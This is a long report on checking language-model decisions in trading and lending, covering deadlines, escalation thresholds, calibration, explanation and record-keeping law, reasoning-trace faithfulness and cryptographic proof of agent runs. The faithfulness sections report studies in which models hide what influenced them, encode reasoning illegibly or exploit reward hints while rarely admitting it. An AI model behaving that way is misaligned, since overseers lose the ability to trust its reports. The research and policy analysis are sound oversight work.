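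(share on time) × (share late) × (average value of late answers − average value of timely ones),

or 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002 = 0.050. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared only similar cases, the prediction was still about twice the delivered value. The overestimate appeared again in 300 new decisions. Haiku without reasoning had delivered more than Haiku with reasoning in the main test, but that result didn't repeat.

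In a separate test with a 60-second deadline, reasoning was clearly better than answering directly, and its advantage was 0.118 units larger than at 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without reasoning, showed no clear difference in the same comparison.

Whether an answer meets the deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In another test, it started when the measurement became available, not when the system sent its request to the model. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5% of answers missed the 2.1-second deadline, with or without reasoning. A fund should likewise start the clock when the press release is published.

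A system can miss its deadlines when demand is high, just when it has the most to check. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor with a deadline of 45 seconds. The share of reasoning answers that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% with eight simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. The processor's total output tripled, but it generated each answer at about half the speed.

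A sudden market fall could overload a fund's verifier, because many strategies would submit orders at once. If the verifier approves orders by default when time runs out, nearly all of them would pass unchecked. Rejecting them by default would almost stop the fund's trading and could block the sales that would protect it.

### Which cases deserve a longer look

The fund doesn't have to examine every order for the same length of time. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) notes that a uniform limit on reasoning can be inefficient because tasks differ widely in how much computation they need. For approvals, the costs of errors determine which cases to escalate.

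Let p now be the chance that one particular proposal is good. A correct approval gains 1 unit, a false approval loses 20, and a review costs 0.2 units, including the cost of delay. If the reviewer is always right, the expected values are

- approve at once: p − 20(1 − p) = 21p − 20
- reject at once: 0
- review: p − 0.2

Review is better than rejection when p is above 20%. Immediate approval is better than review when 21p − 20 is greater than p − 0.2, which means p above 99%. The fund should therefore approve above 99%, reject below 20% and review everything in between. For a cost ratio λ and a review cost r, the limits are

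reject below r, approve above 1 − r/λ.

If delay raises the review cost r to 0.6, the range for review shrinks to 60–97%. Once r reaches λ/(1 + λ), about 0.95 here, review is never worthwhile and the rule becomes the break-even threshold.

When reviewers can take only a few cases, the ones that most deserve attention, with these numbers, are those the model rates as very probably good. A review at 95% improves on the best immediate decision by 0.75 units, because a false approval and a false rejection would both cause large losses there. At 50%, where the model's prediction is least certain, a review improves on it by only 0.3 units.

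Review costs also depend on how many cases the fund escalates. If cases arrive at random and the time per review varies widely, the average time from arrival to verdict is roughly

(average time per review) / (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use).

If a reviewer needs five minutes per case and is busy half the time, a case takes ten minutes on average, including time in the queue. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average rises to 50 minutes, and some of the approvals will be stale by then. When the queue is long, the fund should narrow the range of cases it sends for review.

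### When the confidence or the reviewer is wrong

The escalation rule only works if p is *calibrated*, meaning that of all proposals given a 90% chance of being good, about 90% are. Suppose the model gives a group of proposals a 99.5% chance of being good, but only 90% are. The fund approves them all, expecting to gain about 0.9 units on each, but loses an average of 1.1. Reviewing them would have gained an average of 0.7.

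To support the 99% limit, the fund would again need about 300 labelled proposals with reported confidence above 99% and no errors among them. It needs fewer cases for lower confidence levels, and it can replace the model's number with the observed success rate. If 75% of the proposals marked "90%" turn out to be good, the fund can treat a reported 90% as 75%.

This correction can't help if the model's confidence doesn't separate good proposals from bad ones, just as FinVerify's abstentions didn't. Shared blind spots are worse, since the model may be highly confident in proposals whose errors it can't detect, and the rule then approves those proposals without review. A fund should therefore also send a small random sample of the model's most confident approvals to a reviewer.

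Calibrating the model's confidence about a trade's merit would take the fund too long, for the same reason that it can't measure whether its approvals make money. The rule is more useful for factual claims, such as whether the $4 billion forecast refers to this year.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer passes good proposals at rate t and bad ones at rate f, the value of a review becomes

pt − λ(1 − p)f − r.

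The table uses the same costs as before. In all but the first row, the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good proposals.

| Reviewer | Reject below | Approve above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 20% | 99% |
| Passes 10% of bad proposals | 75% | 98.6% |
| Passes 30% of bad proposals | 89% | 98.2% |
| Passes 70% of bad proposals | 95.0% | 95.9% |

The reviewer's errors mostly affect the lower limit. If the fund keeps its 20% limit but the reviewer passes 10% of bad proposals, escalating a proposal with a 30% chance of being good loses 1.3 units on average, while rejecting it outright loses nothing. The last row is close to what Jin and colleagues measured when small models judged their own wrong answers. With such a reviewer, almost no proposals are worth escalating.

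The fund should measure f on escalated cases. These tend to be difficult, so a reviewer who catches 95% of the errors in ordinary cases may catch a much smaller share in escalated ones.

### Fast answers followed by slow ones

Xia and colleagues describe *cascades*, in which a fast model handles routine cases and passes the hard ones to a slower model. This saves computation but delays the hard cases, which both models must process in turn.

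Barazandeh and colleagues tested a version that avoids the second wait by requesting a fast and a reasoned answer at the same time. The system uses the reasoned answer if it arrives before the deadline and the fast one otherwise, and rejects the sample if neither arrives in time. They first simulated this with recorded answers at five deadlines. It earned slightly more than the better of the two modes at each deadline, by 0.0077 units per decision (interval 0.0013 to 0.0123). The gain was largest at the 2.1- and 4-second deadlines, where the reasoned answer was often late.

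The arrangement cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. In a live test with 600 new cases, the gain was 0.0125 units, but the interval included zero, so the test gives the idea only modest support. But model calls are cheap compared with the fund's $200,000 order, and a fast answer is useful to have ready when a slow one fails.

The best single model also depended on the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues gave several Claude models 480 cases, divided equally among easy, conflicting and hard ones. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning delivered the most, 0.284 units per decision, while Opus 5.5 delivered 0.047 because most of its answers were late. When the system could wait for all the answers, Opus reached 0.454, close to the maximum of 0.476. For deadlines of 4 seconds or more, the best model was a version of Opus with faster output, which cost twice as much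 per token.

Opus chose the best action in 88% of the hard cases, compared with 17% to 28% for Haiku and Sonnet without reasoning. A fund has to recognise such cases before it can send them to the stronger model.

Barazandeh and colleagues defined a case's difficulty by whether two simple rules got it right, one based on the latest quality measurement and the other on the average. Both rules were right on easy cases, one was right on conflicting cases, and neither was right on hard cases. Before selection, these groups made up 79.6%, 17.9% and 2.5% of all cases.

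Escalating whenever the two rules disagree would catch all the conflicting cases but none of the hard ones. There were only two possible actions, so when both rules were wrong, they agreed. The random sample of confident approvals would include some hard cases. If the fund reviewed 5% of the cases on which the rules agreed, it would examine about one hard case in every 800 decisions.

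## What law and supervisors require to be explained

The duty to explain a decision depends on whom it affects and which supervisor the firm answers to, and very little on how much computation went into it. If the small fund's verifier stops the order for the car parts maker, no law obliges the fund to tell anyone why. But a lender that refuses a loan has to give the applicant reasons, even if a model decided in under a second.

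What counts as an explanation depends on who needs it. A refused applicant wants to know why they were refused, a supervisor wants to reconstruct what happened, and the managers responsible for a system need evidence that it works.

| Decision | Owed to the person affected | Records for a supervisor | Understanding inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution's own trade | Nothing | The order, its terms and times, and in the EU who or what decided on it | Tests of the system, and staff who know how it works |
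| A retail customer's trade | In the EU, a statement of why any advice suits the customer; usually nothing for a refused order | The order and the customer's account | The same for the broker's systems, but not for an agent the customer brings along |
| A loan refused to a person | In the US, the specific reasons; in the EU, the procedure that led to an automated refusal | The application, the information used and the notice | Validation of the credit model |

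Most of these entries are based on binding rules. The main exception is the last column for US and UK banks, where supervisors rely largely on guidance, which describes good practice but creates no legal duties of its own.

### Reasons for a refused loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. The lender must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within the 30 days it has to announce its decision. Larger businesses have a more limited right. A broker must generally give reasons for refusing a customer a margin loan, because the loan is credit, but not for refusing an order.

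The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB doubts that more than four reasons would help the applicant.

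Under the interpretation, a lender that scores applicants by adding up points can choose its reasons for a denial in two ways. It can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 50 |
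| Use of existing credit | 30 | 40 | 62 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 20 | 22 |

The largest shortfall is in payment history (25 points) when compared with those who just passed, but in the use of existing credit (32 points against 30) when compared with all applicants. With only three factors, the lender would probably list both, but with thirty, the two methods could produce different lists, and either list would comply.

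Regulation B treats every system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental". A language model that reads a whole application doesn't score it by assigning points, so it probably counts as judgmental. The lender's reasons must then relate to what was "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but no person makes the decision when a model does. The lender must still give reasons, and the regulation's official interpretation offers no method for finding them.

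Extra checks can change which reasons a lender must give for refusing an applicant. If the applicant fails the credit score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the score but is refused after a later review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a middle band and the lender refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both. A lender that refuses low scores, approves high ones and sends the rest for review therefore has to record which route each application took.

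The interpretation has no rule for decisions made by vote. Suppose five of nine runs of a model judge return a refusal, three citing missed payments and two citing income. Both are arguably principal reasons, but the lender would have to decide that itself. Fixed-rule checks are much easier to explain. If code refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender only has to name the bankruptcy.

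### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders using artificial intelligence not to rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms if the listed reasons didn't accurately and specifically identify why they had refused credit. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty. They have a point about the level of detail, since the official interpretation doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted. But it does require accuracy, so ticking the wrong box would have been a violation even before the circular.

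On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's notice, gives general reasons: the agency wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it thought nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. In the notice, the CFPB criticised an earlier opinion on fees for account information but did not specifically object to either circular on credit refusals.

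The NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation all remain in force, and that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. This seems right, and the official interpretation carries more weight than a circular because the statute protects lenders who follow the interpretation in good faith. A lender that ignores the rules is now less likely to face action from the CFPB, but applicants can sue, and other federal and state authorities can still act.

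The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026, but did not change the duty to give reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments remove the test for unintended discriminatory effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

### The procedure behind an automated decision

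The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's personal data, so it covers a refused borrower but not a fund's order for shares. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Firms may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

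In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A lender therefore probably can't avoid Article 22 by adding a human verifier who almost always follows the model's recommendation.

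In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (Dun & Bradstreet Austria). A customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment, and an Austrian court had already found the company's explanation inadequate. The CJEU held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can test such a statement by rerunning the case with one figure changed, several times if the model's answers vary.

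A US notice can list just "income" as a reason, whereas the European explanation must convey how the system used the income figure. The words "actually applied" also mean that a general brochure about the scoring system may not be enough if the system processed this applicant's file in an unusual way. If the firm considers the details a trade secret, it must submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the applicant may see.

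Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, provided the decision significantly affects the person and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision needn't be fully automated. Because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't grant the same right, it should mainly help borrowers whose applications were decided by a person with the help of a model.

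Trade approval is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a card company's fraud check doesn't fall under that heading. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but doesn't mention decisions on individual insurance claims.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027 either.

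### Records that let a supervisor reconstruct a trade

US brokers must record the terms of each customer order and when they received and executed it, and keep these records for at least three years. They must keep similar records of trades on their own account. Investment advisers registered with the SEC must keep a note of every order for five years, and the note must name the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. A language model isn't a person, so an adviser would presumably name whoever is responsible for the model. The manager of a $10 million fund would usually be too small to register with the SEC, and state rules might apply instead.

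Since 2018, EU transaction reports have included one field for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the one responsible for executing it. If one model proposes a trade and another approves it, the firm still has to decide which of them to name as responsible for the investment decision.

These records show that a fund bought 5,000 shares at a certain time and price. They don't have to include the reason for the trade, so they could be complete without revealing that the model mistook a 2028 target for this year's forecast. Brokers must also keep business communications, but it is less clear whether messages between two models count.

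FINRA, which regulates US brokers, requires every member firm to maintain a supervisory system with written procedures. The rule doesn't mention language models. Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools* (2025) notes that FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes FINRA's rules as "intended to be technologically neutral". DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says FINRA expects firms to adapt their written procedures to the technology they use.

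FINRA's 2026 report discussed AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that an agent may act beyond what its user intended, and that long chains of steps can make its results hard to trace. It suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used. A broker without these logs may struggle to show that it supervised the agent, although failing to keep them doesn't by itself break a rule.

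Bank supervisors have begun to ask similar questions. Reuters reported in October 2026 that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, carried by Khaleej Times). The following month, one of them issued a framework that mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. For a trade, that would presumably mean the model versions, the prompts, the documents the models read, the result of each check and the final order. If the system chose among ten versions of the trade, an investigator might also need the nine it rejected.

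Nobody has to keep such a file when a retail customer's own agent trades. The broker records the order, but the reasons are recorded only if the customer's software stores them.

### What the firm itself has to understand

The EU's RTS 6, the source of the order limits described earlier, sets the clearest binding duty to understand a trading system. It requires compliance staff at investment firms that trade by algorithm to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. The firm must test the algorithms before use and validate its systems every year in a report that senior management approves. In the US, FINRA requires the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's algorithmic trading strategies to pass an exam and register as securities traders. If a strategy consists largely of instructions to a language model, this requirement may well apply to whoever writes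 them.

The standard text on model risk for US banks was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

Under SR 26-2, a bank should examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. The bank should also subject the model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A second language model that reviews the first one's trades would not count as effective challenge, however useful its reviews are. The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk of models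 that rely on the same data or assumptions, which is close to the problem of shared blind spots.

Comparing outputs with outcomes is practical for a credit model, because thousands of borrowers repay or default, but much less practical for judgments about whether a trade is worth making.

The guidance is explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

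The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that rest on no statistical or financial theory, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank checked its orders with a coded position limit and a language model, the guidance would cover neither check. It would cover only conventional statistical components, such as a credit score or a volatility estimate. Under the same footnote, banks should decide for themselves which controls suit everything else.

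The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, issued with *Super Intelligence* (2026). That title uses the new name an executive order gave artificial intelligence, so the framework also applies to ordinary language models. It covers credit decisions and market activities, among others. Its central principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

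According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework sorts uses into four illustrative risk tiers, partly by whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as notices to refused borrowers. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the one below. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

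State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It sets out five principles on identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs badly. The PRA expects banks to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework for managing model risk. Unlike the US texts, SS1/23 sets supervisory expectations, though not binding rules, and it has no exception for generative AI. None of this bank guidance applies directly to the small fund.

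### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

US supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to language models instead of writing new ones. The reason, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, is that supervisors judge the risk of a particular use and don't restrict a bank merely because its technology is new. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also argues that examiners have tools they can use now. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks remain responsible for controlling it in the meantime.

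Critics reply that general principles leave firms to answer the hard questions. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this objection to SR 26-2, especially about agents. The agencies excluded generative AI, which is some evidence that they didn't think the existing principles could be applied to it unchanged.

The OCC has acknowledged that testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if a supplier can change the model, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The test with 300 wrong proposals described earlier supports a claim only about the version tested. If the supplier updates the model every two months, the bank may need 1,800 wrong proposals a year to keep making the same claim. A neutral rule that requires adequate testing doesn't specify whether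 the bank must repeat the test after each update.

Technology-neutral rules seem to work better when they require a result than when they require a procedure. A lender must give a refused borrower accurate reasons whether it uses a points score or a language model, and if it can't, the problem is with its system rather than with the law. Model validation is a procedure that supervisors developed for models that stay the same between tests. The critics' case against neutral rules is stronger here, and more specific guidance on retesting would help.

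New rules about models also wouldn't settle who is responsible when a retail customer's own agent trades. The existing duties fall on brokers, advisers and banks, not on customers. Somebody would first have to decide whether the broker, the agent's developer or the customer should be responsible for the agent's decisions, which is part of what Foster and Sherman asked the SEC.

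## What a record of reasoning and checks can explain

A lender that owes an applicant accurate reasons, or a bank that wants to reconstruct a trade, could store everything its models wrote while reaching the decision. Much of that text would read like an explanation, but it may not reflect what led to the decision.

Suppose the small fund's verifier, a language model, refuses the order for the car parts maker's shares and writes that they look expensive. The verifier had also seen an email in which the portfolio manager complained about the company. If the fund reruns the case several times without the email and the verifier now approves, the email made the difference. The shares may well be expensive, but that isn't why the verifier refused. Researchers call a reasoning trace *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

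Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may encode its reasoning in word choices that a reader can't interpret. No single test detects all three. Most of the figures below come from tests that use planted hints, which mainly detect the first.

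### Tests with planted hints

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, then check whether the answer changed and whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit such hints for reward admitted doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

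Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. The five hints that were added text made a model switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace showed the model relying on the hint. By this measure, 69.7% of the traces did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

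Young also used a looser method, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain keywords and sent the remaining traces to three other models.

| Hint | Sonnet's judgement | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
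| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows that a trace can mention an influence without admitting to it. Nearly all the traces apparently mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A model might mention that opinion, write that it will work out the answer itself, and then give the professor's answer. Similarly, if a trading model's trace lists an analyst's report among ten sources, a reader can't tell whether the report was decisive.

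The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition. Some answers may also have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Young ran each question once per condition, with settings that reduce this variation but may not remove it.

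Much of what the models disclosed appeared only in their traces. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Part of the gap may be because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Even so, a fund that stores only the final explanation could lose most of the evidence about what influenced the model.

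### Influences that arrive through tools

A trading agent gets much of its information from tools that fetch emails, filings and prices. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether getting information through tools affects what reasoning traces disclose. They asked 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The models also received cues about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or as a tool result. Some cues were plain summaries, and others were raw material such as emails or browsing history.

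If a share c of answers follows the preference, and the traces disclose the decision to follow it in a share v of those, the share of hidden influence is

c × (1 − v).

For all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the same text arrived through a tool. It was also higher for raw material than for summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons. By this measure, a trace is most likely to omit influences like the portfolio manager's email.

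Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. But if the models gave less weight to tool results, more of the matches in the tool-result cases would be coincidences, with no influence to disclose.

Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably fix the gap between tools and user messages. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

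For the newest commercial models, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remain legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so these results don't show whose traces are most faithful. Developers also have reason to withhold raw traces, since competitors could train on them, so a fund may have only a summary to store.

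Explanations still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result also held for reasoning traces. A fund could therefore use its verifier's explanations to anticipate how the verifier will treat similar orders. That is weaker than knowing why the verifier refused a particular order, and a borrower who was refused a loan would want to know why.

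### What search leaves out of the record

Suppose the fund's proposer writes 20 versions of a trade, and a model judge scores them from 0 to 100. A version that recommends buying the parts maker's shares gets the top score, 86, and goes through. Its trace contains the proposer's case for buying. The proposer wrote this case before the judge scored anything, so it can't explain why the judge preferred this version. The trace also doesn't include the other 19 versions, so a reader wouldn't know if 15 of them had advised against buying the shares at all.

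Selection also changes what the winning trace is likely to contain. Suppose each version has a 5% chance of mistaking the company's 2028 target for this year's forecast, which makes the purchase look better than it is. The chance that at least one of 20 independent versions contains the mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the judge misses the mistake and gives the highest score to a version that contains it, the mistake will appear in 64% of the selected traces instead of 5%. Someone who reads only the approved proposals would conclude that the proposer misreads most press releases.

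Sometimes the main reason for a selection is luck. Suppose one version deserves one point more than another, but the judge's scores scatter by 5 points when it rescores the same text. The better version will then win only about 56% of the time. The judge can still write a confident paragraph about why the winner was better.

A full account of the decision includes all the candidates, their scores, the threshold, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. The threshold shows whether a score of 86 passed comfortably or narrowly. The number of attempts matters because, as in the earlier resampling example, proposals accepted on later attempts are less likely to be good. The stopping rule shows whether the search ended as planned or somebody kept it running until it produced the trade they wanted.

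Storing all this takes little space, since twenty traces of 2,000 tokens each take up roughly 160 kilobytes. The complete file would show how the system selected the trade, but not why the judge gave it 86 points. The fund would have to rely on the judge's own reasoning to explain the score, and that reasoning may be unfaithful too.

### Four records of one refused trade

Suppose instead that the fund submits only one proposal for the parts maker, based on the misread forecast, and the system rejects it. Depending on how the system works, the fund might have one or more of these four records.

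| Record | What it contains | What it can prove | What it could be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's trace | The case for buying, with the 2028 target presented as this year's forecast | What the proposer wrote before the refusal | Reconstructing the proposal |
| Judge's critique | A remark that the forecast may be for 2028, and another that the shares look expensive | What the judge wrote when it refused | Reasons for an affected person, if reruns confirm them |
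| Debate transcript | Arguments for and against, and each agent's changes of position | Who argued what, and in which order | Reconstructing the process and supervising it |
| Fixed-rule log | The rule that failed, the two years it compared and the quoted passage | That the rule requires a refusal for these inputs | Reasons for an affected person, and records for a supervisor |

All four proofs assume that nobody has altered the stored record. The reasons given to an affected person would matter only in a decision such as whether to grant a loan.

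The proposer's trace helps locate the mistake because it shows where the wrong year entered the argument. It can't explain the refusal, since it contains only the case for approval.

The judge's critique at least concerns the refusal, but it contains two reasons, and either could be the decisive one. Guan and colleagues object that a model judge gives a verdict without an explanation that a machine could check. The fund can partly make up for this by rerunning the judge with one fact changed, as a lender could to test its stated reasons. If the judge refuses in nine runs out of ten with the wrong year and in two out of ten with the right one, the year clearly affected its decision.

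Huang and colleagues built a trading system that logs every proposal, critique, revision and score in its agents' debate, and later steps can't overwrite the log. In the most structured version, each figure in the agents' briefing has a label. Agents number their claims, cite the labels as evidence, and list the claims that support each position in the portfolio, so an investigator can trace a position back to the figures the agents cited for it.

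But such a chain of citations doesn't show that the cited figures caused the decision. The agents often gave up their own views, so one of them might cite a new claim when it had merely gone along with the others. The system also sometimes averages the agents' final portfolios. This may produce a portfolio that no agent proposed, and the transcript contains no argument for it as a whole.

The fixed-rule log comes closest to a complete explanation. For each check, FinVerify records the rule, the function that ran, the result, the authority consulted and the passage used. In some checks, a logic solver also identifies which number or formula conflicts with the others. Anyone with the same code and inputs can repeat the check. The fund must store the version of the rule that was used and a copy of the evidence, because a later version might give a different result.

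Such a log can accurately record the reason for a wrong refusal. FinVerify had a named rule and evidence even when it rejected agents' answers that the dataset labelled correct. But the log shows a reviewer which figure to look up, so the mistake is easier to find than one in a page of general criticism.

### Proof that a process ran

Whoever runs an agent (the host) could fake any of these records by changing the agent's outputs, replacing its model or writing the decisions by hand. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues report in *VET Your Agent* (2025) that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their system, VET, lets an outsider check that a decision came from the agent the host claims to be running. It records an *execution trace*, the sequence of model calls, tool calls and responses.

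The host first publishes an identity document that lists the agent's model and tools, digital fingerprints of the code that prepares requests and reads responses, and the method for verifying each part. To prove that it called a model, the host operates the encrypted connection to the provider jointly with an independent notary, and neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a fingerprint of the exchange without seeing its content. The host can later reveal parts of the exchange while keeping others, such as passwords, secret, and anyone can check the revealed parts against the signature.

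A faster method sends the request through a relay, called a proxy, that runs inside secure hardware and confirms what passed through it. But the proxy handles the content unencrypted, so secrecy depends on the hardware.

Grigor and colleagues used both methods in VeriTrade, a demonstration agent that trades cryptocurrency. It fetched public market data through the proxy and used the notary for decisions made by Claude Haiku 4.5. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the notary and 4.2 seconds with the proxy alone. At a delay cost of 0.05 basis points per second, the extra 1.6 seconds would cost $1.60 on the fund's $200,000 order.

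In a separate benchmark, a direct call to the same model took 1.8 seconds, compared with 2.0 through the proxy and 2.5 with the notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a notarised call took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Most of that increase would affect long debates rather than single approvals.

The proof shows that the provider's server returned a particular response to a particular request, and that the request fitted the published design. VET relies on the provider and the data sources behaving correctly, so the proof would still be valid if the provider quietly ran a different model. Proving the model's computation is far slower. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per token for a network with only 61,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

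None of this shows that the judgement was sound. If the model mistakes the 2028 target for this year's forecast, VET will provide strong evidence that the model made this mistake and that nobody altered its output afterwards. That evidence doesn't prevent a bad trade, but it helps to settle who is responsible for one.

VET also can't reveal a search that the host keeps secret. The host could run the agent 20 times and publish only the decision it likes, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can choose which outputs to disclose and can present old proofs as new. They suggest timestamps to address the second problem. To detect hidden runs, an auditor would also need someone other than the host to count all the runs.

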